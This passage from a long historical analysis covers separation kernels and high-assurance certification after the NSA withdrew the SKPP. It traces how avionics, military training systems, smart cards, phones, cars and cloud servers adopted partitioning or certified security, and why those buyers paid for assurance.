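When the NSA withdrew the SKPP, it still called separation kernels and the SKPP's control over individual programs "sound design choices for security-critical systems", according to Aviation Today. It also told vendors to keep consulting the SKPP when they built separation kernels. But it would no longer support certifying operating systems on their own, and would instead look at the evidence for a complete system in its context. The NSA believed that a kernel's conformance to the SKPP did not, by itself, give enough confidence that the larger system protected classified information.

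In the supply-order device, for example, the guard could accept forged signatures even if the kernel were flawless, and a purchasing officer who saw only the kernel's certificate would not know.

The NSA was already thinking along these lines by January 2009, when it published advice for engineers building embedded systems on secure real-time kernels. The advice covered caches, direct memory access, devices, scheduling and the re-evaluation of components. For one scenario, the NSA (2009) told engineers to redesign the system because no reasonable guidance would give enough protection.

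The NSA was right that a kernel's certificate doesn't make a system secure, but it could have kept certifying kernels while also requiring whole systems to be evaluated. Evaluating a whole system still requires examining its kernel, and an earlier evaluation of the kernel can save much of that work, a promised benefit of MILS. Once the NSA stopped certifying kernels, every project had to reassess the evidence for the kernel's security or take the vendor's word for it. The NSA no longer had to maintain certificates, but some of the work probably shifted to the projects.

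### Green Hills and SYSGO on an old certificate

Nine years after the withdrawal, two vendors disagreed in *Aviation Today* about whether the SKPP still mattered. Aviation regulators were considering cybersecurity rules, and Richard Jaenicke, a marketing director at Green Hills, argued that INTEGRITY-178 had a head start because the SKPP was much stricter than the aviation standard. Markus Jastroch of the German company SYSGO, which makes the competing separation kernel PikeOS, replied that to his company's knowledge nobody had maintained any SKPP certificate since 2011, so any hardware or software vulnerabilities found since then remained in the certified products.

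Jaenicke conceded that this was "technically correct" but called it irrelevant. He said the public catalog of known vulnerabilities had no entries for INTEGRITY-178, and that Green Hills built new versions on the certified code to deal with new threats. For each program that needed the highest assurance, the company supplied current evidence at the SKPP level.

The empty catalog is weak evidence. Researchers can only report flaws in products they can get, and few outsiders have both INTEGRITY-178 and the hardware to run it on. An entry can also matter a great deal to a kernel's users without naming the kernel, because the catalog lists processor flaws under the processor. One example is Spectre, a family of attacks published in 2018 that leaks data by exploiting the way processors guess what to do next.

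The lapse of Green Hills' certificate doesn't show that the company neglected its product, which weakens SYSGO's complaint too. NIAP had archived the profile, so Green Hills could hardly renew a certificate the government no longer offered.

Jaenicke's better argument was that each customer gets updated evidence. This is close to what the NSA asked for in 2011, and it resembles the way military sites approved the Standard Mail Guard. But only Green Hills and its customers see the evidence, so nobody else can judge how good it is.

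SYSGO said it continually renewed its own certificates with Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). Those certificates were newer but much less demanding. The BSI had certified PikeOS 4.2.2 in 2018 at EAL3, with an added requirement for handling reported flaws, according to sec-certs. EAL3 involves no formal proof. An aircraft maker in 2020 could therefore choose a kernel that evaluators had examined very deeply about ten years earlier, or one they had examined recently but lightly. Both companies were trying to sell to aircraft makers, and each cited the measure on which its own product did better.

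### NIAP's narrower profiles

NIAP, meanwhile, moved away from assurance levels. Each of its profiles now covers one type of product and lists the required checks. *NIAP's Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles*, from Corsec, a consulting firm that helps vendors through evaluations, attributes the change partly to the time and expense of evaluations at higher EALs. NIAP wanted quick, cheap evaluations so that more vendors would take part and agencies would have more choice.

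In 2014 NIAP set out, in Policy Letter 12, which products it would accept. According to atsec's *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*, a February 2025 version adds that a profile must cover a product's core function, defined as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed".

NIAP's *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems*, which the BSI worked on with NIAP for a time, is a good example of the new approach. It covers the kernel, its drivers, shared libraries and some applications. Unlike the SKPP, it treats the hardware as a platform outside the evaluation. That removes most of the difficulties the NSA had with workstations, but only because evaluators no longer check the firmware and device controllers.

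As a result, the list of products grew much longer. In December 2023 NIAP's portfolio had more than 215 products in over 1,000 configurations, according to Rolf (2023), in *Secure by Design/Secure to Market/Secure by Default*. The NSA also runs the Commercial Solutions for Classified program, which uses NIAP-validated components to protect classified data. The longer list deals with GAO's 2006 complaint that agencies could not find the products they needed, but it doesn't replace the deep examination that the SKPP required.

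NIAP has no obvious protection profile for a kernel sold for its separation. Its *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2019) covers systems without fixed limits on response time, but products such as INTEGRITY-178B and VxWorks are real-time systems, which must meet such limits. The nearest alternative is the *Protection Profile for Virtualization* (2025), for software that runs virtual machines. A separation kernel that hosts Windows might qualify, but its certificate would not reflect any formal proof of the kernel.

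### Europe kept certifying kernels

European governments and vendors continued to use assurance levels, and the European Union paid for two attempts at a new separation kernel profile. The first, EURO-MILS's *Common Criteria Protection Profile* (2016), required at least EAL5 with additions. The second came from certMILS, a four-year project that began in January 2017. Its draft *Base MILS Platform Protection Profile* (Rico, 2018) covers what all separation kernels have in common. Optional modules add further functions, so the maker of a simple kernel doesn't have to meet requirements written for a complex one.

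The certMILS team had studied what went wrong with earlier profiles and looked for support early. In autumn 2018 it presented the draft to about 40 people at a workshop in Amsterdam and circulated a questionnaire, which 12 people completed. They generally agreed that separation kernels needed a profile. The eight answers to a question about what level of certificate they needed ranged from EAL3 to EAL7. One respondent wanted high EALs because the customers would mostly be governments, while another wanted to concentrate on vulnerability testing and avoid "unnecessary red tape".

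Vendors didn't have to wait for them to agree. The Common Criteria let a vendor write its own security requirements and be evaluated against those, as SYSGO did for PikeOS in 2018. SYSGO later announced EAL5+ certification for PikeOS 5.1.3 on three processor families, including the x86-64 processors in ordinary PCs (*PikeOS achieves Common Criteria (CC) level EAL5+ Security Certification*). According to sec-certs, Germany has also certified L4Re, Kernkonzept's separation kernel, whose evaluation papers date from 2024 and 2025.

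| Kernel | Vendor | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| INTEGRITY-178B | Green Hills | SKPP, in 2008 and 2011 |
| VxWorks MILS 2.0 | Wind River | In evaluation in 2009, no SKPP certificate |
| LynxSecure | LynuxWorks | No SKPP certificate |
| PikeOS | SYSGO | EAL3 with an addition in 2018, later EAL5+ |
| L4Re | Kernkonzept | German certificate after papers of 2024 and 2025 |

The x86-64 certificate is at EAL5, which doesn't require the formal proofs that the SKPP did, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the NSA's finding that this kind of platform was too complex. SYSGO's announcement also names whole families of processors rather than a single board, which suggests that the German evaluators assumed that much of the hardware worked correctly. If so, SYSGO avoided the NSA's problem with the platform's complexity by making a more limited claim.

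European certificates now come under the EUCC, an EU scheme based on the Common Criteria and set up by a 2024 regulation. Only national authorities may handle certification at the scheme's "high" level, according to a German report in the sec-certs database. The NSA gave up that role for operating systems. Certificates also need renewing, because in 2019 the countries that recognize each other's Common Criteria certificates limited them to five years.

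In 2026, a vendor can therefore still get a German government certificate for a separation kernel, though at a lower level than the SKPP required. The United States has no replacement for the SKPP, and Green Hills Software's *Security-Critical Overview* still advertises the 2008 certificate. An American program office that wants the same depth of evidence has to get it from the vendor and find its own experts to check it, which few buyers outside defense could do.

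## Why defense and avionics kept buying

Separation let aircraft makers and military programs carry fewer computers, which gave them a reason to pay for it that most offices lacked. An office that needs a second PC for a second network pays for the machine and loses some desk space, but an aircraft has to power, cool and wire each extra computer and carry its weight on every flight.

### Fewer computers on an airliner

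Airliners traditionally had a separate computer system for each function, such as the autopilot or flight management. This federated architecture contains faults well because the functions share so little that one can crash without disturbing the rest. But Rushby (1999) explained to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* that it uses a lot of hardware. Important functions also need redundant hardware, typically at least four copies for the primary flight controls, three for the autopilot and two for flight management. The major functions of a large aircraft could need up to 50 processors.

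Integrated modular avionics (IMA) puts several functions on a shared computer system, so a faulty function can overwrite another's memory or use up all the processor time. Rushby gives the example of the spacecraft Phobos 1, which was lost when a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function.

A partitioning kernel prevents both kinds of interference by giving each program a fixed memory area and fixed time slots. If the program that runs the waste water system hangs, the kernel cuts it off at the end of its slot, and the flight management program starts on schedule.

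On the Boeing 787, for example, a central computer called the common core system replaced more than 100 separate boxes, according to Mike Sinnett, Boeing's chief systems engineer for the aircraft (Aviation Today, *Boeing 787*, 2005). *Integrated Modular Avionics* (Aviation Today, 2007) covers the results that Boeing and Airbus claimed for their new airliners, and *Boeing Integrated Avionics Takes Another Step Forward* (Aviation Today, 2003) describes the older 777.

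| Aircraft | What shares the computers | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 777 | Processing for 10 systems | First such system on an airliner |
| Boeing 787 | Up to 80 functions | More than 100 boxes removed; avionics 2,000 pounds lighter than on comparable aircraft |
| Airbus A380 | 22 functions | Half as many part numbers for processor units |

The 2,000-pound saving, roughly the weight of ten passengers, covers the whole avionics suite, including wiring, so the kernel accounts for only part of it. But Boeing could hardly have put so many functions on shared processors without partitioning.

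Partitioning also lets Boeing buy the functions separately. GE, which took over the supplier of the core system, counts 80 applications from more than 60 vendors. If a program behaves the same whether the other partitions are full or empty, its vendor can test it without the other programs, and the aircraft maker can replace it without replacing them. Sinnett said that if Boeing wanted to add a function ten years later, it would not be "held hostage by the maker of that central core system".

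The shortage of software that hurt SCOMP and LOCK mattered much less here. An airliner's flight computer doesn't need to run Windows, and the aircraft maker pays suppliers to write the programs the computer does need.

Rushby considered the objection that cheaper hardware would make separate computers affordable again, but answered that they had other drawbacks. For example, the autothrottle controls thrust and the autopilot controls pitch. A change in either affects the other, but no common function coordinated the two systems. Separate computers were also inflexible, because one faulty processor could ground an aircraft even if the others had spare capacity.

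### What partitioning saves on certification

The safety guidance DO-178 has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for software with no effect on safety. IBM's *DO-178C compliance* lists 71 objectives that a developer must meet at Level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E.

Partitioning lets a developer certify each function on a shared computer at its own level. Without it, all the software would have to be certified at the level of the most critical function, because a fault anywhere could bring that function down.

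Suppose a computer runs 20,000 lines of Level A software and 80,000 lines at Level D. Synopsys' *Coverity Risk Mitigation for DO-178C* puts the typical cost of certification at $25 to $100 per line. Synopsys, which sells software testing tools, doesn't tie these figures to levels, so the first row below assumes $25 for Level D and $100 for Level A. AFuzion, a consultancy, found much smaller increases between levels on its drone projects. Its percentages imply that Level A costs about 56% more than Level D, so if Level A costs $100 per line, Level D costs $64.

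| Assumed cost per line | Everything at Level A | Each function at its own level | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $100, D: $25 | $10 million | $4 million | 60% |
| A: $100, D: $64 | $10 million | $7.1 million | 29% |

The kernel also needs Level A evidence, which reduces the saving on the first aircraft, but its vendor can spread the cost of that evidence across several aircraft. Wind River (2022) lists the same kernel, VxWorks 653, on the 787, the 767 tanker, the A330 tanker and an upgrade of the C-130 transport. The aircraft maker saves again whenever it changes a Level D function, because it doesn't have to redo the Level A work on everything else.

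So a kernel with strong evidence can lower an aircraft maker's total assurance costs, while producing that evidence only added to costs for Honeywell and Digital.

The cost per line was not unusual by aviation standards either. LOCK's formal work cost roughly $3.5 million for 115,887 lines, or $30 per line in dollars of about 1990. Even doubled for inflation, that falls within Synopsys' range. The comparison is rough, because Synopsys has a reason to make certification sound expensive and LOCK never finished its evaluation. But it suggests that A1 work, which computer companies considered unaffordable, cost about as much per line as aircraft makers routinely pay.

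### Approval before the aircraft can fly

Aircraft makers pay because they can't sell an airliner for passenger service without a type certificate, which is a regulator's approval of the design. In Europe, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* covers software on all type-certified aircraft. A developer may propose a method other than the one it describes, but has to convince the regulator that the alternative works.

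The same rule applies to every competitor, and the regulator keeps products without the evidence off the market. This deals with the "lemons" problem, because no rival can undercut a careful vendor by skipping the evidence. The rule also prevents the waivers that Honeywell complained about, because an airline that wants its aircraft quickly cannot drop the requirement. In a study that ran until 2014, the FAA concluded that complying with the guidance was generally expensive but had helped to produce software with an excellent service record.

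Long security evaluations do less harm when the aircraft itself takes years to certify. Airbus applied to the FAA for certification of the A380 in August 1998 and received it in December 2006. INTEGRITY-178B's first security evaluation took three years and five months, less than half that time.

The maker can then spread the cost over the whole fleet. By June 2005, three years before the planned start of service, Boeing had commitments for 203 of its 787s. Spreading $10 million of certification over those alone would add about $49,000 to each aircraft, or less than 0.05% of a price above $100 million.

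Aircraft makers also keep hardware for a long time and replace it when they choose. Boeing replaced the 777's original shared computer with one that weighed 32 pounds less and used 39% less power. For the 777X, a later version of the 777, it chose a core system that GE says shares components with the 787's, so some of the engineering for the 787 is also used in the 777X.

However, the regulators were asking for evidence about safety. The 787's core ran VxWorks 653, which had no SKPP certificate. Airliners therefore show that customers will pay for partitioning backed by strong evidence, but they are weak evidence of demand for protection against a skilled attacker.

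### Four classifications in one training system

Military programs wanted that protection, and many had the same shortage of space. The NSA's 2009 advice to engineers, *Information Assurance Guidance for Systems Based on a Security Real-Time Operating System*, attributed the interest in secure kernels to smaller, lighter, lower-power equipment, or to more functions in the same space.

In air combat training, for example, an F-35 may train with an older F/A-18, but some data about the F-35 is too highly classified for the F/A-18's equipment. The Navy could treat all the data as if it had the highest classification, which engineers call running at "system high", but that would exclude equipment and partners approved only for lower levels. It could also fit a separate encrypted radio for each classification, but a fighter has little room for them.

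Rockwell Collins, now part of Collins Aerospace, built the KOV-74, a four-channel encryption device that handles data from unclassified to top secret at the same time. Shephard Media's *Rockwell's MILS device gets NSA Type 1 certification* quotes a company vice president as saying that this took more than six years of work with the NSA. Few commercial products would still be viable after a wait that long.

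The Navy's Tactical Combat Training System Increment II (TCTS II) uses the same approach in aircraft pods and ground equipment. Suppose an F-35 simulates a missile shot at an F/A-18. The F/A-18's crew needs to know that their aircraft was hit, but they don't need the sensor data behind the shot. One partition can hold the sensor data and another the result, with a guard between them that lets only the result through.

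The Navy paid for the system's development. Shephard Media reports an initial award of $142 million to Rockwell Collins and Leonardo DRS, with options for production. Collins Aerospace (2020) says the system reuses the accredited security architecture, encryption unit and guard of an earlier test-range program, which is the kind of saving MILS was meant to provide.

Reuse still required another approval. In 2018 the US office that approves guards introduced stricter rules, called "Raise the Bar". Collins had chosen Green Hills' INTEGRITY-178 tuMP, a later version of the kernel in INTEGRITY-178B, and obtained approval for the guard under the new rules, according to Green Hills Software's *U.S. Navy Tactical Combat Training System Increment II (TCTS II)*. The Air Force has since joined the program, and Defense Advancement's *USAF Selects Collins Aerospace for Next-Gen Air Combat Training System*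 reports that the service can avoid paying for a separate training application for each aircraft type.

Collins chose the kernel in January 2020. Super Hornets from a carrier air wing first flew training sorties with the system in January 2026, at Fallon in Nevada, according to NAVAIR's *Advancing the fight*. An office would probably have replaced its PCs in those six years.

This is stronger evidence than the 787 that customers will buy high assurance for security. But Leonardo DRS (2023) notes that the system can also run at system high, and a unit that always runs it that way gets little from the separation. Customers can also buy a secure kernel to meet safety requirements. Green Hills told Aviation Today that the F-35 and the C-130J transport use INTEGRITY-178 for safety-critical applications. The kernel's security certificate also covered one processor card on the F-35, so that sale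 probably involved both safety and security.

### A proof about one processor

Rockwell Collins built a separation kernel into the microcode of the AAMP7G, a processor for embedded systems. The company had presented the technique in the context of both integrated modular avionics and security in *A High Assurance Partitioned Development Environment* (2003).

Greve, Richards and Wilding (2004), in *A Summary of Intrinsic Partitioning Verification*, describe the proof. Take any block of memory, X, and two possible states of the processor. Suppose that three things are the same in both states:

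- the partition that is running
- the contents of X
- the contents of every block that belongs to the running partition and that the policy allows to affect X

The theorem shows that X still has the same contents in both after the next step. If the secret partition is running, X belongs to the unclassified partition and the policy allows no flow between them, then no block qualifies under the third condition. The secret data therefore can't affect X. The theorem covers only the contents of memory, so it doesn't rule out leaks through timing.

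The proof was about a model of roughly 3,000 lines, written to follow the microcode closely. In March 2004 an NSA team compared the model with the microcode, which took up most of the evaluation. A computer could replay the proof in about four hours, so checking it was easy. In May 2005 the NSA certified the processor to handle everything from unclassified data to top-secret codeword material simultaneously.

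The AAMP7G avoided much of the trouble the NSA later had with PCs. Rockwell Collins owned the design, so evaluators didn't need another manufacturer's secrets. It also advertised a longer life cycle than other commercial processors had. A business that wanted to run ordinary office software would have had no use for the AAMP7G.

Turnstile, a guard built on the AAMP7G, dealt with ordinary software by moving it to other processors. Bortz, Greve and colleagues (2007), in *Turnstile*, describe a box half a rack unit high with three small Linux computers around the AAMP7G. A message from the classified network goes through these steps:

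1. A Linux computer receives the message and handles the network protocols.
2. A simple hardware device moves the message to the AAMP7G.
3. The guard software compares the message's labels with its rules. One rule might pass top-secret messages only if their labels mark them as releasable to Australia.
4. If the message passes, another device moves it to the Linux computer on the receiving side. If it fails, the guard drops it and records the reason.

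Handling a message of up to 1 kilobyte takes at most 40 milliseconds, not counting the time taken by any programs the customer adds. Customers can put their own software on the Linux computers, and only the guard software needs the deepest analysis. Separate partitions inside the AAMP7G hold the audit and health-monitoring programs, so those programs can't interfere with the guard.

The design resembles Rushby's 1981 network of separate machines more than a single partitioned computer. Its security also depends on accurate labels. If an attacker on the classified side can mark a secret message as releasable, the guard will pass it unless something else protects the labels.

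Rockwell Collins called Turnstile "accreditable" under the intelligence agencies' strict rules for guards. Unlike the "certifiable" kernels that Green Hills mocked, Turnstile used a processor that already had an NSA certificate.

### Reusing safety evidence for security

Greve and colleagues point out that security engineers call the AAMP7G's mechanism a separation kernel, while safety engineers call it a partitioning system. A vendor can therefore use much of the same evidence for both markets, including requirements, design documents, tests and change records. Green Hills Software says its kernel met DO-178B Level A and the SKPP at the same time.

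Besides the safety evidence, the company had to produce the proof and covert channel analysis that the SKPP required, and an analysis of vulnerabilities on the particular hardware. A safety review, which is mainly about accidents, doesn't require these.

Under Rushby's definition of partitioning in memory, software in one partition must not change another partition's code or private data, or command its devices. A program that could read another partition's memory without changing anything would meet this definition. That might do no harm on a passenger aircraft, but in a training pod it could expose top-secret data.

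Processor registers, which hold the values a program is working on, cause a similar problem. When the kernel switches partitions, it can save time by leaving old values in some registers. This is safe if the next program never relies on those values. But a program in the secret partition could put part of a secret in a register just before its time slot ends, and a program in the unclassified partition could then read it. A kernel that leaves old values in registers could therefore pass a safety review but fail a security review.

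Safety engineers try to show that failures are independent and that dangerous combinations are very unlikely, but an attacker can cause several failures at once.

Conformance labels are even weaker evidence. The FACE standard for military avionics software, which TCTS II follows, requires ARINC 653, but Rapita Systems warns that meeting either standard doesn't guarantee robust partitioning.

By 2020 the FAA was imposing special security conditions on new airliner designs and planned to turn them into general rules. Collins has taken part in research, funded by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, on using the formally verified seL4 kernel to protect against deliberate attacks (Hatcliff, Robby and Belt, 2025, *Protecting Safety-critical Software Intensive Systems From Malicious Action*).

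### The conditions these buyers share

The 787 and TCTS II meet the same five conditions: someone other than the user can refuse approval, the configuration stays fixed, the product has a long life, sharing hardware saves a lot, and the buyer can afford the evidence. NetTop's customers and ordinary companies met fewer of these conditions.

| Buyer | Approval | Hardware and service life | Saving from sharing | Who bears the cost |
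|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, for the 787 | Regulators demand strong safety evidence | Fixed, in service for decades | More than 100 boxes | Boeing and its suppliers, through the price |
| US Navy, for TCTS II | The NSA and the office for guards demand strong security evidence | Fixed by the program, in service for years | One system for four classifications | The government |
| Intelligence agencies, for NetTop | Officials accepted moderate assurance | Ordinary PCs, replaced often | Several PCs per desk | The government |
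| Ordinary companies | Usually none | Ordinary PCs and servers, replaced often | Small, with few separate networks | The vendor, unless sales recover it |

The agencies that bought NetTop had money and wanted fewer PCs, but they accepted far less assurance than high-assurance products offered because officials approved NetTop for limited use. Savings from sharing hardware create demand for separation, but buyers will probably choose the cheapest separation that the approving authority accepts. Approval rules alone don't create demand for a shared computer, since an aircraft maker can comply by using a separate computer for each function.

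Satellites offer some independent support, because weight and power matter there too. The European Space Agency's *New generation aircraft offer key to slimmer smarter satellites* describes how the agency's engineers looked to the 787 and A380 for ways to reduce the number of processors on a spacecraft.

The list could fit these cases too well, since it was drawn from them. Evidence against it would include a regulated buyer with fixed hardware and a lot to save that chose weak separation even though the approving authority insisted on strong evidence, or a company that paid for high assurance on office servers when no rule required it. Smart cards, phones and cars are a harder test, because their buyers rarely ask for separation and the products sell in the millions.

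## Where separation and high assurance did reach ordinary customers

Certified separation kernels stayed in defense and avionics, but separation and high assurance both reached ordinary customers in other products. Manufacturers built the same kind of separation into phones, cars and servers, mostly without a certificate. A recent smartphone, for example, uses some later version of the separation that LOCK or Rushby's kernel provided. Chip makers earned hundreds of high-assurance certificates for products far smaller than an ordinary operating system, and anyone with an electronic passport probably owns a product evaluated at EAL5 or close to it.

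### Smart cards and the high certificates

A smart card contains a chip with its own processor, memory and small operating system. Banks and governments use these chips to hold secret keys that nobody should be able to copy, not even the cardholder.

The Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products List*, the official register, had 1,786 active certificates in 2025. Of these, 712 were in the category for chips and smart cards, and 39 were in the one for operating systems. Across all categories, 529 were at EAL5 or above.

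The register doesn't break down each category by level, but a minimum share for smart cards at EAL5 or above can be estimated. The register lists 902 active certificates at EAL4 or above. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) found that smart cards held 72% of the certificates in that range in November 2023. If that share has stayed the same, other products hold about 253 of the 902. Even if all 253 were at EAL5 or above, smart cards would still hold the other 276 of the 529 certificates at those levels, or 52%.

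Smart cards' true share is probably much higher, since many other products stop at EAL4. Slegers (2017), in *CC for Smart Cards and Mobile Security*, put it at 98% of all certificates since 1999 with the highest level of vulnerability analysis, in which evaluators try to break the product as a very capable attacker would. His counts are rough because not every certificate states that level, and they leave out some close relatives of smart cards, such as the security chips in PCs.

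High-level evaluation has become routine for these chips. Vendors completed 15 Orange Book evaluations at B2 or above between 1984 and 1998. In 2024 alone, evaluators certified 125 products at EAL5 or above, according to *CC Statistics 2024* by the Spanish testing laboratory jtsec. The levels aren't equivalent, since EAL5 requires much less proof than A1, but 49 of the 125 were at EAL6. The four manufacturers with the most certificates that year were the chip makers NXP, Samsung, STMicroelectronics and Infineon.

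France, the Netherlands and Germany issued 508 of the 529 active certificates at EAL5 or above. The United States issued none, because NIAP no longer uses assurance levels.

Card makers also achieved what MILS had promised, which was to evaluate a part once and reuse the result. Slegers describes a card as a stack of four layers:

1. the chip
2. a library of encryption functions
3. a platform such as JavaCard, which runs small programs from different companies and keeps them apart
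4. the programs themselves, such as one for a passport or a bank account

A company can certify its layer by relying on the certificates for the layers below, even if other companies, laboratories and countries produced them. Janovsky and colleagues found that 62% of certified smart cards reuse a certified component, compared with under 3% of products unrelated to smart cards.

With reuse, a delay or flaw in one layer affects every layer above it. The German and Dutch authorities also require a new evaluation of the oldest certificate in a stack every 18 months. Card makers can plan for this because the chip changes only when its manufacturer changes it. In an earlier study, *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice*, Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier found that vendors kept 22% of certified products under a formal maintenance agreement, or about 15% when smart cards were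 excluded.

### Why evaluation pays for a card

Most Common Criteria evaluations cost hundreds of thousands of euros. A chip maker that spends $1 million on an evaluation and sells 50 million chips adds two cents to the cost of each chip. LOCK's $3.5 million of formal work would add seven cents per chip at the same volume.

The code is also fairly small, since a card has no screen, disk or third-party drivers. But attacks on a card are harder to resist than attacks on an office computer, because the card's owner may be the attacker and can take it to a laboratory. Attackers can measure a chip's power use or radio emissions while it computes and work out the secret key from the pattern.

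Evaluators deal with this by estimating how hard each attack is. In the system Slegers describes, an attack gets points for the time, skill, inside knowledge, sample cards and equipment it needs. The laboratory scores both inventing the attack and repeating it. An attack that needs an expert at both stages gets nine points for expertise alone. To pass at the highest level, a card must withstand every attack the laboratory knows of that scores below 31.

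A card that survives every known attack may still have vulnerabilities. But a bank mainly needs to make stealing a key cost more than the key is worth, and a point score roughly estimates that cost.

Low cost is only part of the reason the cards are certified. The organizations that issue or accept them also demand certificates, though consumers never do. The European Union requires certified cards for the tachographs that record truck drivers' hours, and for electronic signatures with the same legal force as handwritten ones. Governments set requirements for passports, and the payment card networks have their own approval process. A chip maker without the right approval can't sell to these customers.

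Cards therefore meet four of the five conditions that military and aircraft buyers share, all except a large saving from sharing hardware.

### Caernarvon aimed higher than buyers asked

Small code and huge smart card sales were not enough to make the most secure card succeed. IBM tried to build such a card with its Caernarvon operating system, which aimed for EAL7, the top of the scale. *Lessons Learned Building the Caernarvon High-Assurance Smart Card Operating System* (Karger, McIntosh and colleagues, 2010) describes the attempt. Paul Karger had earlier helped design Digital's VAX kernel.

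Caernarvon applied mandatory access control to programs from companies that didn't trust each other. Suppose an airline issues a frequent flier card, and a hotel chain later joins the scheme. The passenger can download the hotel's program onto the same card. The operating system gives that program its own access class, so it can't read the airline's data unless the rules allow it.

The system had about 47,000 lines of code, less than half the size of LOCK's TCB, but its documentation ran to several thousand pages. Seven organizations in five countries worked on it, including Philips, which made the chip. IBM kept the total cost confidential but published each task's share of the cost over four years.

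| Task | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Developing and documenting the operating system | 44% |
| Testing | 24% |
| Formal modeling | 10% |
| Vulnerability analysis | 9% |
| Evaluation of software and hardware | 7% |
| Hardware documentation | 6% |

Formal modeling and evaluation together took 17% of the money, while ordinary development and testing took 68%. The split is a little misleading because the Common Criteria also added to the work of development and testing. At EAL7, for example, the tests had to exercise every line of code. The team spent years of labor on tools, partly because it couldn't buy suitable ones for a smart card processor. One standard set of encryption tests could have taken months to run on the card, so Karger and colleagues suggested agreeing with the evaluators on a subset.

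The extra work included a formal model, which exposed a mistake in the written security policy, and a code review, which found a shortcut in the digital signature software. The shortcut always set the first bit of a supposedly random number to zero, which would have helped an attacker recover the secret key.

The partners knew that a long project might lose its funding, so they finished one part early, an encryption library certified at EAL5+ (EAL5 with extra requirements) that Philips could sell to its other customers. The library brought in money and experience but delayed the operating system. Karger and colleagues observe that high-assurance projects usually take longer than companies are willing to fund them, and managers often cancel them near the end.

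By 2010 parts of the Caernarvon work were in commercial servers and smart card products, but the complete operating system does not appear ever to have earned an EAL7 certificate or gone on sale. The main reason seems to be that buyers didn't require it. After 2001 the US government had called for electronic passports and for employee identity cards that would resist tampering and terrorists, which seemed to offer Caernarvon a market, but agencies buying cards asked only for EAL4 or EAL5. Karger and colleagues concluded that a cheaper product with less assurance will always win unless the buyer demands more. They also noted that a government can't require a product that doesn't exist yet, and that vendors won't build one until somebody requires it.

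The people who gave this account wanted their project to succeed and had reason to blame the buyers. But a competitor's experience suggests that EAL7 was technically achievable. Klein, in *Operating System Verification*, reports that the industry had mostly given up on EAL7 for JavaCard because of the cost. After a research project formally modeled the platform, the card maker Gemalto began selling a certified platform based on essentially the same proof technology. Even so, the official register for 2025 lists only five active certificates at EAL7, compared with 171 at EAL6. Most card makers certify only to the level their customers' rules require.

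### Separation inside phones, cars and servers

The phone industry adopted separation for much the same reason as aircraft makers. A smartphone has to run both the user's applications and the software that controls its radio, which must respond within strict time limits. Many phones used a separate processor for each. Motorola's Evoke QA4, released in 2009, avoided the cost of a second processor by running both on one, with a small kernel called OKL4 keeping them apart.

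OKL4 came from Open Kernel Labs, a company founded by researchers in Sydney. By 2012 the company claimed its software was in more than 1.5 billion devices. Many of these were phones with Qualcomm radio chips, where the kernel probably served mainly as a compact base for Qualcomm's own software, so the figure overstates manufacturers' demand for separation. OKL4 had no high-level security certificate and no complete proof. Klein puts kernels of this type at around 10,000 lines, which is small enough for evaluators to examine thoroughly, but phone makers didn't ask them to. General Dynamics, a defense contractor, bought Open Kernel Labs in 2012.

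The same research community produced seL4, the kernel whose code a team in Sydney proved correct in 2009. The Chinese car maker NIO uses it in SkyOS, the vehicle operating system it launched in 2024. Car manufacturers are now merging what were once dozens of separate control computers, as Boeing did on the 787. NIO sells a few hundred thousand cars a year, and its older models don't have SkyOS, so this deployment is much smaller than OKL4's. It isn't clear whether the seL4 proofs cover the exact version and processor settings in NIO's cars. No car regulation requires a kernel with such a proof.

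Apple has added compartments called exclaves to its newer devices. Its main kernel, XNU, is large, and attackers have repeatedly taken control of it. Exclaves run outside XNU's control on a separate small kernel. Among other things, they protect the indicator that shows when the camera or microphone is on, so an attacker who controls XNU can't secretly record the user. Apple designs the processor, both kernels and the device, so it didn't need any other company's permission or technical secrets. But it has published little about how exclaves work and no high-assurance certificate for them, so outsiders mostly have to study the code themselves.

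Google has come closest to combining mass sales with a certificate. Its protected hypervisor, pKVM, arrived with Android 13 in 2022. Normally the Linux kernel inside Android can read all of the phone's memory, including that of any virtual machine. pKVM runs with more privilege than Linux and controls the tables that determine which memory Linux and each virtual machine can reach. When a protected virtual machine starts, pKVM removes its memory from the tables for Linux, so an attacker who takes over Android still can't read it.

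In August 2025 Google announced that pKVM had earned Level 5, the highest level of SESIP, a certification scheme for connected devices that builds on the Common Criteria. The laboratory Dekra evaluated pKVM. Level 5 includes the same top level of vulnerability analysis in which smart cards held nearly all the certificates, but it doesn't require a formal proof of the code. No law appears to have required the certificate. Google may have sought it to reassure banks and other firms that want to run sensitive software on phones.

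In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small component of the software that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on its new Graviton5 processors. Amazon chose formal proof over certification, and says its engineers have verified that the component isolates the machines from each other and from Amazon's own staff. Customers can run the same Linux systems as before. Amazon designs the processor, paid for the verification, and can spread that cost across very many rented servers. The proof covers the isolation component and relies on assumptions about the hardware.

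### Type enforcement after LOCK

Secure Computing reused LOCK's type enforcement, a table of what each group of programs may do with each kind of data, in a commercial firewall called Sidewinder. The firewall reached far more users than the Standard Mail Guard did.

A firewall of the 1990s often ran a mail program that accepted messages from the internet. On an ordinary Unix machine, an attacker who broke into that program could often take over the whole system and change the firewall's rules. Type enforcement puts the mail program in its own domain, which has no access to the rules, so the attacker can read or delete mail but can't open the firewall.

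Type enforcement suited companies better than secrecy labels did. Smith notes that LOCK's mechanism shared key features with the Clark-Wilson model, a set of rules for protecting commercial data from unauthorized changes. Another firewall vendor, CyberGuard, used multilevel labels instead. Smith, who spent years on such systems, found it very hard to reason about how labels behave. He needed six months at LOCK to feel confident, and labels could still surprise him afterwards.

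Firewall customers also did not need to run their own applications on the product, which removed the problem that had limited SCOMP. But Sidewinder put type enforcement inside a full Unix kernel, so its TCB was far larger than a security kernel, and LOCK's proofs did not apply to it.

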